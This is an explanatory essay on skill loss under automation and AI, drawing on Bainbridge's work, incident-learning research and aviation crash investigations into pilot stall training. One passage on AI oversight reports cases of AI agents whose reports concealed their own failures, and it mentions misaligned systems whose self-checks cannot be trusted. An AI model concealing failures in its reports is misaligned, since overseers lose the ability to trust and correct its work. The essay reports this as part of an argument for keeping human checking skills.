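# Investigated air crashes and slow skill loss under AI: how dependence on automation gets noticed and corrected

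## Automation, lost skill and the steps needed to correct it

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Autopilots fly most of an airliner's route, control systems run chemical plants, and artificial intelligence (AI) now drafts contracts, reads medical scans and writes software. People who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it. This loss of skill may do no harm while the machine works, but it matters when someone has to do the task without the machine or judge whether the machine did it properly.

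Commercial aviation can discover that pilots have lost skill because its crashes are investigated. In 2009, Air France flight 447 stalled (its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up) and crashed. After a crash like this, government investigators ask what the crew did with the controls and why trained pilots would do that. The answer may involve how rarely those pilots flew by hand. Such a crash is a focal event, meaning a sudden, visible failure with a date, a place and identifiable victims.

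Suppose a firm of tax accountants has left its calculations to an AI system for fifteen years, and nobody there can work through a difficult return alone anymore. The firm may have lost as much skill as the flight crew did, but nobody has a reason to ask about it. The returns go out on time with fewer mistakes than before, no client has complained, and no agency has a duty to investigate.

### Skill with and without the machine

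Deskilling happens when a person or organisation loses a skill through lack of practice. For example, a driver who knew a city's streets might switch to satellite navigation and, ten years later, be unable to cross town without it. Never-skilling happens when newcomers don't acquire a skill because a machine does the work they would have learned from. The driver's daughter, for instance, never learned the streets because she has followed spoken directions since her first driving lesson.

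Both words are now common in medical education. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) adds "mis-skilling", where a learner adopts the machine's errors as sound practice. The father may get his knowledge back with some practice, but the daughter has to learn it from the beginning and needs a teacher who still has it.

Assisted performance is how well people do a task with the automated system available, such as how quickly a driver reaches an unfamiliar address using a phone's navigation. Unaided performance is how well the same people do the task without the system, such as how quickly the driver makes the same trip when the phone's battery is flat. Nobody can infer the unaided time from the assisted one. One reason, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) takes from research on learning,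 is that the effort that makes a task hard to learn can also make the learning last, so people may retain little from a session that a good tool made easy.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of how automation erodes skill comes from industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) considered control rooms where designers had automated the normal running of a process and left a human operator to take over when something went wrong. Designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can, so the operator gets the tasks the designers could not automate, which tend to be the hard ones.

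She starts with manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. The timing this takes fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant "may now be an inexperienced one". By the time the operator has to take over, something has already gone wrong, and the remedy probably calls for unusual actions. An operator who is out of practice also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

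Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they recall often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also need to know what the process is doing at present. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to work this out, but someone who has to step in at once doesn't have that time.

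Bainbridge argues that operators cannot rely on watching closely to stay sharp. She cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

The first people to monitor automated plants had run those plants by hand, and Bainbridge warned that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. As operators lose their skills, new staff may never learn them, yet the plant may run well for as long as the experienced operators remain. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, practise on a simulator, although simulators cannot prepare them for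 faults that nobody has foreseen.

Her paper is a five-page argument built on other people's studies, and it gives no rate at which skill decays. Later work supports the general claim but shifts its emphasis. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews research that found that unused skills decay, and that cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones. On that evidence, the operator's knowledge is at more risk than his manual skills.

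### Why better automation hides the loss

Bainbridge observed that frequent alarms keep a plant's operators in practice. They also let a manager see how well the operators cope. As a control system becomes more reliable, operators lose more skill and managers have fewer chances to notice. If the system needs a human takeover once a month, a manager can watch staff work unaided twelve times a year, but if it needs one every ten years, the manager sees this only once a decade, when the staff have gone ten years without practice.

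Gan and Gan quantify part of this with an economic model. An organisation uses an automated checker and its own staff to find errors, and decides how much practice to pay for. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is running, so the organisation pays for less practice. With the weakest checker in their illustration, the organisation catches 86.8 percent of errors in normal operation and 75.0 percent when the checker first fails. With the best checker, it keeps up no routine practice, and catches 99.3 percent in normal operation but 21.5 percent when the checker first fails.

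These figures come from a model, not a real workplace. In the model, the better checker lowers the minimum expected cost of errors and upkeep combined, so the figures don't show that it is a bad purchase. The model assumes that managers foresee the decline and accept it, so the weak reserve does not come from carelessness. It also assumes that the organisation starts rebuilding as soon as the checker stops, which is why most of the gap closes within ten periods. That recovery depends on somebody recognising the failure immediately.

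### The corrective loop

Noticing a problem is only the first step in correcting it. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from a European association of safety specialists, divides learning from an accident into reporting, analysis, planning a remedy, carrying it out and monitoring the effect. According to the guidelines, an organisation learns only if it completes every step. The five steps of this corrective loop can be restated, to fit slow skill loss as well as crashes, as a signal, attribution to a cause, a recommendation, an action, and a check that the action worked.

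The correction loop starts only when there is a signal that something has gone wrong. A large accident is itself a signal, and according to the guidelines, investigations usually begin with large, visible failures. Smaller events provide a signal only if somebody reports them. People hold back when they fear blame, when a bonus depends on accident-free days, or when nothing came of their last report.

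If an organisation doesn't trace a failure to its cause, or stops too early, it fixes the wrong thing. When investigators conclude only that "the operator skipped a step", the result is a reprimand, whereas finding out why operators no longer understand the step's purpose may lead to different training. Lost skill is easy to miss because in a single incident it looks like one person's mistake.

A recommendation names a change that a particular body could make to address the cause. Without one, people may agree on what went wrong and still have nothing definite to do. Acting on the recommendation requires someone with the authority and money to make the change. The ESReDA guidelines describe incident databases that become a "cemetery for reports", full of findings on which nobody acted. The final check shows whether the remedy works. If an airline adds a training module but never tests its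 pilots afterwards, it will not find out whether the training worked until the next accident.

Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, surveyed 303 safety professionals in seven Dutch sectors. Of these, 65 percent thought their organisation investigated incidents well, 60 percent that it planned remedies well, 51 percent that it carried them out well and 38 percent that it evaluated them well. Since each stage depends on the output of the one before, the researchers multiplied the shares and concluded that organisations use less than 10 percent of what they could learn from incidents.

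That figure is doubtful because it equates the share of people satisfied with a stage with the share of lessons that survive it, and assumes that the stages succeed or fail independently. If the firms that investigate well are mostly the same firms that follow up well, the share doing everything well could be as high as 38 percent. The weak points are better established than the total. Asked to name their organisation's main bottleneck, 20 percent of respondents chose evaluation and 19 percent chose reporting, more than chose any other step. In case studies of three companies, the researchers found no example of anyone evaluating whether a remedy had prevented later incidents. Reporting and evaluation, at opposite ends of the process, are therefore difficult even for firms that have accidents to learn from.

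### Which lost skills matter

Many skills have disappeared without harm. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* gives the examples of archers, who lost their work to gunpowder, and copyists, who lost theirs to the printing press. Electronic calculators caused alarm in schools in the 1960s, but according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the fears proved unfounded, and schools kept the core of arithmetic while shifting their teaching towards higher-order reasoning. The same article reports doubts about comparing AI with calculators, because AI affects judgement and interpretation as well as calculation. In an essay on medical training, the physician Grover accepts that some never-skilling is almost certain, since insisting on manual work is inefficient where a safe, regulated automated method exists. The remaining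 decision is which skills doctors can let go and which they must keep at a baseline for safety.

A workable test of whether a skill is worth keeping is whether people may one day need it to overrule, replace or check the machine. Doctors overrule recommendations that do not suit a patient, staff take over a system's work during an outage, and engineers check AI-written code before it goes live. Armies do not need archery for any of these purposes, and losing a skill that nobody will need again may do little harm.

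The test is harder to apply than it looks, because a task people no longer need to do may still teach them a skill they need. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes junior staff whose routine drafting and idea-generation used to build the judgement they would later need to recognise bad output. Gan and Gan point out that simulations or designed exercises can sometimes build that judgement in place of routine work, but someone has to check whether they do for each task.

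Human checking matters even more with AI. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, including by interpreting, overriding and reversing their output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. It argues that a person who spends the day approving an agent's steps gets little practice at the task itself, and so loses the knowledge needed to approve them soundly. Newcomers may never gain that knowledge. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, but its concern has some independent support. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by Green of 41 government policies requiring human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight those policies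 expect.

People most need their own unaided skill when the AI they rely on has aims that differ from theirs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "misalignment" for AI systems pursuing goals that differ from human intentions. A user can often ask an ordinary faulty tool to recheck its work, but a misaligned system's recheck is itself suspect. Mitchell and colleagues cite cases of agents whose reports concealed their own failures. Unaided skill gives people one way to judge the work without relying on the system, but it may not be enough. Bainbridge noted that when a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can verify its decisions in real time. Some harms from AI could also be irreversible, according to Grey and Segerie, and a process that makes corrections only after harm occurs would not protect people from those.

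### Three separate claims

The worry about AI and lost skill combines three claims, and evidence for one does little for the others.

Bainbridge's reasoning makes skill loss under AI likely, and a few recent studies of AI users have measured it, but the evidence was thin until lately. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) searched systematically for medical papers on the subject and kept 22. Six were interview studies of what people believed about AI, and the other sixteen were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. The review also notes that AI can build skill, for instance through tutoring systems that adapt to the learner.

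People may also fail to notice the loss, or notice it late. The detection lag is the time between when a skill starts to decline and when someone able to act notices. Natali and colleagues call the process gradual and often imperceptible, and Jacob Sherson, who directs a research centre on hybrid intelligence at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". These are expectations, and they are hard to test because every measured case of skill loss is one that somebody noticed.

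The most serious claim is that the loss becomes irreversible because the people, knowledge or authority needed to rebuild a capability are no longer available. Natali and colleagues take up the psychologist Gary Klein's idea of a "second singularity", a turning point at which repeated delegation to machines ends in a permanent loss of know-how. Slow recovery is a lesser problem. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, new training takes four periods to have any effect and staff lose a tenth of their capability in each period, so an organisation has to begin with about 37 percent more skill than it needs, which is expensive but possible. A profession could fail to notice a loss for years and still repair it with a few months of practice, or see the loss clearly but have no remedy because the last people able to teach the skill had already gone.

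## How a crash investigation changes pilot training

Treaties and national laws require people to report an airline crash, a specialist body to investigate it, and the authorities that receive its recommendations to answer them. Correction can therefore begin without a whistleblower or a curious manager. Two crashes in 2009, one in the Atlantic and one near Buffalo, New York, helped push regulators in Europe and the United States to change how airline pilots practise recovering from a stall. In both places, the last of the new requirements began to apply about ten years after the crashes.

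### From the first report to a cause

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets the international procedure for investigating air crashes. The convention is the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airlines' trade association, IATA, the country where a crash happens must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and the country where its operator is based. It must also open an investigation or hand the task to another country, and each notified country may send a representative.

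The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) puts a similar duty on individuals. Anyone involved who knows of an accident must tell the investigators without delay. That includes the crew, the airline, the mechanics, the manufacturer, the people who trained the crew and the regulator's own staff. An airline can't decide for itself that a crash doesn't count, because the regulation counts a flight as an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, if the aircraft suffers major damage, or if it goes missing. The duty also covers serious incidents, in which an accident was highly probable.

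Investigators then secure the evidence. Airliners carry two flight recorders, one for the aircraft's movements and control positions and one for the sounds in the cockpit. Under European Union rules, the lead investigator takes control of both, and may call witnesses, request medical tests and see the files of the airline and the training school. When the question is lost skill, the files matter as much as the recorders, because only the files show whether anyone had taught or tested the right response.

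Annex 13 also requires each country to keep its investigators independent of its aviation regulator. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress created the board within the Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated the two in 1974, because an accident may expose faults in the system that the department regulates. In 2025, for example, the board listed weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, as a contributing factor in the blowout of a panel on an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737.

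Formal rules on independence don't guarantee that an investigation will be independent. According to ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest*, ICAO decided to tighten Annex 13 after concerns about whether some recent investigations could proceed independently or be completed.

Safety investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts. Under the European Union regulation, a cause can be an action, an omission, an event or a condition, and naming one implies no fault or liability. A prosecutor may run a separate inquiry into the same crash. The regulation bars most uses of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings outside safety investigations, although a court can release them if it decides the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. This separation gives pilots and mechanics less reason to hide what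 they did.

Investigators should publish the established facts within thirty days of an accident that attracts wide public attention. They send a draft of the final report to the other countries involved for comment, and should publish the final version within twelve months if possible. If they miss that date, they must publish a progress statement on every anniversary of the crash.

### Investigators advise and regulators decide

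A final report usually contains safety recommendations, though investigators can also issue them earlier. The NTSB sent urgent recommendations to the FAA 37 days after the January 2025 midair collision near Washington.

Neither the NTSB nor its French counterpart, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), can compel anyone to follow a recommendation, but both are entitled to an answer. *49 USC 1135* gives the U.S. Secretary of Transportation 90 days to state in writing whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, adopt it in part or refuse it. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) replaced its 1994 procedure for these replies with a new order. Its agencies, including the FAA, now have 30 days to answer urgent recommendations, must meet the NTSB at least every quarter about open ones, and must tell the department's leadership when the two sides reach an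 impasse. The order also uses gentler wording, having agencies "identify barriers" to adoption where the statute allows a refusal.

In Europe the recipient also has 90 days to reply, and must give reasons if it takes no action. The investigators then have 60 days to say whether they find the reply adequate, but neither side can force the other to change its position.

Keeping investigators separate from regulators is slower than letting them issue orders, but otherwise they would eventually have to investigate a crash in which their own rules played a part. Money is another reason to separate the roles. Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, in *Up in the Air*, that a new FAA rule needs a cost-benefit analysis, while an NTSB recommendation does not. The board can therefore recommend whatever it thinks would prevent the next accident and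 leave others to decide whether the cost is reasonable.

The NTSB follows each recommendation until it closes the file, which "usually takes several years" according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. While a file is open, the board labels the latest reply. The labels, as PHMSA's *Aviation Recommendations* lists them, include "Open Acceptable Response" and "Open Unacceptable Response". (PHMSA is the US regulator for pipelines and hazardous materials, and receives recommendations too.)

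The investigation of a seaplane crash near Mutiny Bay, Washington, led to the correction of a mechanical fault. On 4 September 2022 part of the aircraft's tail control came apart in flight, and all ten people aboard died. Investigators found that a small lock ring was missing. The manufacturer changed its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics repair or dismantle the part, and the NTSB closed the recommendation on 15 April 2026, three years and seven months after the crash. A missing skill is harder to find than a missing ring, whose absence can be photographed. The BEA needed both flight recorders from the bottom of the Atlantic to establish that a skill was missing.

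### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot, with the captain on a rest break, when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed.

At 2:10:05 Universal Time the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls. The speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had slowed far less than that. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed relied on setting a suitable nose angle and engine power, but neither copilot called for it.

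The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up instead, to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague told him they were climbing and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the climb continued. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall, but the copilot selected full thrust and kept pulling up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

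The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. It then stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. By design, the computers rejected the wing-angle readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and without those readings the warning could not sound. When the copilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The captain had returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but nobody in the cockpit identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard.

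The wreck lay 3,900 metres down, and search teams did not recover the recorders until May 2011, 23 months after the crash. The crash had shown immediately that something was wrong, and investigators were already at work, but they could not explain the crew's actions without the recordings. The BEA read out the data by the middle of May and published a training recommendation on 29 July, eleven weeks later.

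The BEA found that the copilots had received no in-flight training at high altitude in hand-flying or in the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Their latest training records also contained no hand-flown stall recovery at high altitude, where an aircraft in normal cruise is already close to the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning. The copilots had met the regulations, which required none of this training. They had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but crews knew the scenario in advance.

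This finding is about skills the copilots had never been taught, so it is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The BEA did not measure whether their hand-flying had declined, but there is some circumstantial evidence that they had little practice. In the six months before the crash, the flying copilot logged 368 hours but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, and airline pilots do most of their hand-flying just after take-off and just before landing. More broadly, the BEA found no convincing sign that airline training in general built and maintained the skills needed to recognise a stall warning.

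Training was also one cause among several. The cockpit had no direct display of the wings' angle to the air and no clear message that the speed readings disagreed. Guidance bars on the pilots' screens may have encouraged the copilot to keep the nose up. The BEA issued 41 recommendations, many of them about equipment, search and rescue, and air traffic control.

In July 2011, the BEA recommended that the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's regulator, require regular exercises in hand-flying an approach to a stall and recovering from a stall, including at high altitude. Its final report, in July 2012, added that pilots should train for surprise. Werfelman (2012) reported in *Expect the Unexpected*, for the Flight Safety Foundation, that the BEA criticised existing exercises as repetitive and too familiar to crews.

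Some of the changes came well before the recommendations. Air France was already replacing the A330's speed probes with a newer model, and finished ten days after the crash. That summer it gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session with high-altitude flight and an approach to a stall. In September 2009 Airbus advised all its customers to practise hand-flying at high altitude. Automatic messages from the aircraft had already indicated a problem with the speed readings, so the airline and the manufacturer could act on a partial explanation.

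A requirement for every European airline took much longer. In May 2015 EASA published standards for "upset prevention and recovery training", which airlines had to include in their courses from May 2016. The exercises include recovering from a stall near the aircraft's maximum operating altitude, which is close to what the BEA had asked for. The standards are an "acceptable means of compliance", so an airline may use another method if it can show that the result is equivalent. A regulation of December 2018 extended the training to people entering the profession, who since 20 December 2019 have had to take a course with at least five hours of theory and three hours of instruction in a real aeroplane. Regulators introduced these rules in response to a series of accidents in which crews had lost control, including Air France 447.

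### Colgan 3407 and the American rule

One of those accidents had happened less than four months earlier, on 12 February 2009. Colgan Air flight 3407, a turboprop, was approaching Buffalo on autopilot when the crew let its speed fall too low. The control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain pulled back on the column when he should have pushed it forward. The aircraft stalled and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one person on the ground.

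In its February 2010 report, the NTSB named the captain's response to the warning as the probable cause. Airlines at the time mostly taught pilots to react at the first sign of a stall, in exercises they were expecting. The NTSB recommended training in unexpected, fully developed stalls that begin with the autopilot disconnecting. The crew of Air France 447 had faced a stall like this, but the NTSB made its recommendation more than a year before anyone heard the recordings from that flight.

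The victims' relatives lobbied Congress, which passed a law in August 2010 ordering the FAA to complete new training rules by October 2011. The FAA had already proposed an overhaul of airline training on 12 January 2009, a month before the crash, but the crash gave it a stronger reason to include stalls. The FAA published the rule on 12 November 2013, two years late. The rule requires airline pilots to practise full stalls, slow flight and loss of reliable airspeed in a simulator, flying by hand. Airlines had until 12 March 2019 to comply, partly because most simulators could not reproduce a full stall accurately and needed new software and approval standards.

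The same law raised the number of flying hours that new airline copilots need, in most cases to 1,500. Both Colgan pilots had more than that. The pressure to act after a crash doesn't always lead to changes that address the cause investigators found.

The table sets the two sequences side by side, with delays to the nearest month.

| Step | Air France 447 | Time since crash | Colgan 3407 | Time since crash |
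|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 June 2009 | – | 12 February 2009 | – |
| Recommendation on stall training | 29 July 2011 | 2 years 2 months | 2 February 2010 | 1 year |
| Final report | 5 July 2012 | 3 years 1 month | 2 February 2010 | 1 year |
| Law ordering a rule | none | – | 1 August 2010 | 1 year 6 months |
| Airline training standard published | 4 May 2015 | 5 years 11 months | 12 November 2013 | 4 years 9 months |
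| Standard applies to airlines | 4 May 2016 | 6 years 11 months | 12 March 2019 | 10 years 1 month |
| Training required for new airline pilots' licences | 20 December 2019 | 10 years 7 months | – | – |

Most of the time between each crash and mandatory new training passed after investigators had identified the training gap. In the Colgan case, the NTSB took a year to identify it, the FAA took almost four more to publish a rule, and airlines then had over five years to comply. In the Air France case, the search for the recorders took nearly two years, but another four years and nine months passed between the recommendation and the deadline for airlines to meet the new standard. Some airlines trained their pilots before these deadlines.

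### Asiana 214

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 307 people aboard died. The weather was clear and the aircraft had no fault. The airport's vertical guidance signal was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent themselves, and extra stall practice would not have helped them.

The aircraft was too high, and while trying to correct this the pilot selected an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. With those settings, the automatic throttle stops controlling speed and leaves the levers where they are. The pilot believed that it would keep the aircraft at its target speed of 137 knots. The speed fell to about 103 knots, and the crew did not notice the drop in time.

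The NTSB reported in June 2014 that the crew had mismanaged the descent and unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control. The contributing factors it listed included the system's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. The board recommended that Asiana let its pilots fly by hand more often, in training and on ordinary flights.

Hand-flying was part of the problem, but the crew also misunderstood what the automation was doing, which can happen even to pilots who fly well by hand. All three crews let an aircraft become dangerously slow. If investigators had looked no further than that, they might have prescribed the same exercise for all three.

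### How often recommendations lead to action

Recipients eventually adopt most NTSB recommendations. The agency has issued more than 15,700 since 1967 and closed over 13,000, and it reports that recipients carried out the recommended action in 82 percent of the closed cases. The 82 percent figure covers railways, roads, ships and pipelines as well as aviation. According to the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, 1,143 recommendations were open on 30 September 2025, 300 of them about aviation.

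The FAA's recent record on NTSB recommendations is weaker than the overall one. In 2025, the NTSB closed 113 recommendations across all recipients as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, an acceptable share of about 90 percent. For the FAA, the numbers were nine and six, or 60 percent. Fifteen cases are too few to establish a trend, but at the end of the year the board considered the FAA's responses to another 60 open recommendations unacceptable. The board's website gives lower overall totals for 2025, 67 acceptable and nine unacceptable, but the share is nearly the same.

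Featherston and colleagues looked at a longer period. Since 2000 the NTSB had sent the FAA 1,396 aviation recommendations, and nearly 25 percent of them, close to 350, either ended as "Closed – Unacceptable Action" or were superseded by a new recommendation after a later crash. The FAA may have adopted the newer version, so the share it finally rejected must be smaller. But when a later crash prompts the replacement, the original remedy was either not in place in time or not enough.

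Of the 187 NTSB recommendations to the FAA that were open when Featherston and colleagues wrote, about a third had an unacceptable response, and 15 had been open for more than ten years. One of the 187, from 2016, would require flight data recorders and regular monitoring of the data on charter and air-taxi flights. The NTSB has repeated it five times, after accidents that killed at least 19 people. Cost is a common obstacle. Featherston and colleagues searched the correspondence on recommendations with an unacceptable response and found the word "cost" in 90 cases.

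European figures are similar. According to EASA's *2025 Annual Safety Recommendations Review* (2025), the agency sent 55 final replies in 2024, and 80 percent closed the recommendation through the action investigators had proposed or an alternative. The investigators were less satisfied, rating 25 of the 35 replies they had assessed by the end of the year as adequate or partly adequate and ten as inadequate.

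### Whether the training worked

There is little evidence that the new stall training made pilots better. The figures above all count actions, and the NTSB closes a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient has done what the board asked or something equivalent, whether or not pilots perform better. Aviation follows recommendations through to closure far more thoroughly than the Dutch firms that Drupsteen and colleagues surveyed, but it is also weak at checking whether the changes worked.

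A good test of the new training would give ordinary airline pilots an unexpected stall in a simulator and compare those who had taken the training with those who had not. Few such results are public. Passing the training itself is weaker evidence, because pilots who know the session is about stalls do not have to recognise one. The Air France copilots had recently completed the unreliable-airspeed exercise, but they still failed to connect it with what they saw over the Atlantic.

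Accident records can't show whether the training works either. No US passenger airline had another fatal stall crash in the ten years between Colgan 3407 and the compliance date, so a clean record since that date could have other explanations. Such crashes are also too rare for a few years without one to be strong evidence. If they happened at random about once every ten years and the training had no effect, the chance of seeing none in seven years would still be roughly even. The case for the training rests mainly on the reasoning that two crews mishandled a manoeuvre pilots had not practised, and that pilots now practise it.

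### What a crash gives investigators

The loop worked in these cases, though slowly, because a crash provides things that each step needs. One is a date, which sets the thirty-day and twelve-month deadlines and the timing of the anniversary statements that embarrass slow investigators. Nobody could have calculated the delays in the table without that date.

A crash also leaves a wreck and recorded data, which investigators use to rule out explanations. The Air France recordings showed that the engines and control surfaces had responded correctly to the pilots throughout, so investigators turned from the aircraft to the crew, and then to the crew's training. While the recorders were missing, the BEA could recommend better locator beacons and more research on ice, but it had no firm basis for recommending anything about stalls.

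The victims of a crash are known by name, and their relatives want to know why they died. European law entitles those relatives to information about the investigation, and in the United States the families of the Colgan victims kept pressing Congress on the issue after news coverage faded. Deaths also count in a cost-benefit analysis, where a regulator has to weigh the cost of training against the accidents it might prevent.

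Each crash also involved an operator responsible for its pilots. Air France, Colgan and Asiana had trained or checked the pilots, kept their files and written the policies, and a regulator licensed each airline. Investigators therefore knew whose records to examine and where to send their recommendations. If a regulator responds with a new rule, it can reach every airline pilot in the country, because none may fly passengers without approved training.

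Finally, airlines know how many flights they operate, so investigators can compare one crash with the flights that ended safely and ask whether it was a rare event or part of a common problem. The BEA studied earlier flights on which A330s and similar aircraft had lost their speed readings, and concluded that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for this and that nobody had corrected the problem.

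## What aviation fails to notice between crashes

Before the Air France 447 crash, other crews had skipped the unreliable-airspeed procedure and landed safely. The BEA found that the industry's feedback systems had failed to identify this pattern.

The industry already knew that the speed probes could become blocked, and Air France was replacing them at the time of the crash. A blocked probe sets off fault messages and can be replaced with a better one. Skipped procedures are harder to detect, because someone has to compare what several crews did with what the manual told them to do, on flights where the readings soon came back and everyone arrived safely. The BEA's recommendations therefore covered how the industry collects feedback from ordinary flights, as well as stall training.

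Pilots lose skill gradually and at many airlines at once, much as accountants or doctors might under AI. Investigators learn from a crash what two or three pilots could not do on one flight, but they learn little about the airline's other pilots or about skills the flight did not call for. Aviation depends on audits, experiments, surveys, voluntary reports and recorded data to find the skill loss that crashes do not reveal.

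### Hand-flying that nobody counted

After several accidents, including the Asiana crash, members of Congress asked for a review of how the FAA oversees pilots' training in automation and hand-flying. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published the resulting audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, in 2016. The auditors visited nine airlines chosen at random from 81 and interviewed the FAA teams that oversee them.

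Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots use automated systems 90 percent of the time, but told the auditors that no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. The FAA had no method for finding out how often pilots flew by hand. Airlines could have worked this out for their own pilots from flight data recordings, which show when the autopilot is on, but only two of the nine airlines had analysed their pilots' autopilot use.

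In January 2013 the FAA sent airlines a safety alert encouraging them to have pilots fly by hand more often, both on ordinary flights and in training. Three years later it did not know whether they had done so. Two of the nine airlines that auditors examined discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these told pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted to the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

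Simulator sessions did not reliably make up for this. None of the initial training programmes stated how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand. The FAA tests pilots on take-offs, landings and abnormal events, but the rules let them use varying amounts of automation during the tests. One pilot who examines others on the FAA's behalf said most of them "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the chance of an error during a graded session. Because a check flown this way measures how well pilots fly with automation, a pilot could keep passing while their manual flying got worse.

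The auditors also looked at pilot monitoring, which means watching the flight path, the automation's settings and the other pilot's actions. The Asiana crew failed at this when they did not notice their speed falling. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. Instructors may well teach it without writing it into the plan, and eight of the nine airlines covered it in courses on teamwork. But FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for the phrases pilots call out to each other, so they could not have judged how well a course taught it.

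The auditors recommended that the FAA define ways to measure pilots' monitoring and set standards for judging whether pilots get enough practice at hand-flying. The FAA agreed to describe what a monitoring pilot should do but rejected metrics as the basis for training. For hand-flying, it cited its 2013 training rule, which airlines did not yet have to follow. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule's new exercises would be enough, and they listed both recommendations as unresolved when they published their report.

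In 1996, thirteen years before Air France 447, the FAA published a study of how crews and automation work together. A joint government and industry group reported in 2013 that weaknesses in pilots' knowledge and skills had led to more handling errors. By the time of the audit, the FAA had been aware of the general problem for two decades but still did not know how large it was.

### Manual skill is several skills

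The experiments suggest that the parts of manual flying skill fade at different rates, though advice to fly by hand more often treats them as one skill. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes a study led by NASA's Stephen Casner in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours in total and 623 in the previous year.

Casner's team first tested how well pilots controlled the aircraft on an arrival flown with the autopilot, then by hand while following guidance bars on the screen, and then by hand using only basic instruments. The pilots said they had very little recent practice at flying without the autopilot or guidance bars, but they left the assigned course on only one of 48 tasks in that condition. Speed errors of more than ten knots occurred on 8 percent of arrival tasks with the autopilot, 23 percent by hand with guidance and 15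 percent on basic instruments, but these differences were not statistically significant. Pilots had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing the assigned speed on 12 of 32 tasks in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

The pilots did worse when they had to work out where they were. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores and follows the route, and had them navigate by radio beacon. All of them had learned this method, but none had used it recently. Every pilot held the right speed, but seven of the 16 misidentified the point at which they had to abandon the approach if they could not land. Six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one completed the exercise without an error.

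The researchers also caused three instrument failures without warning and switched off the system that would normally announce them. When one heading indicator drifted, 15 pilots said something was wrong, but only nine identified the fault. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 noticed and 13 diagnosed it, but 12 strayed from their altitude.

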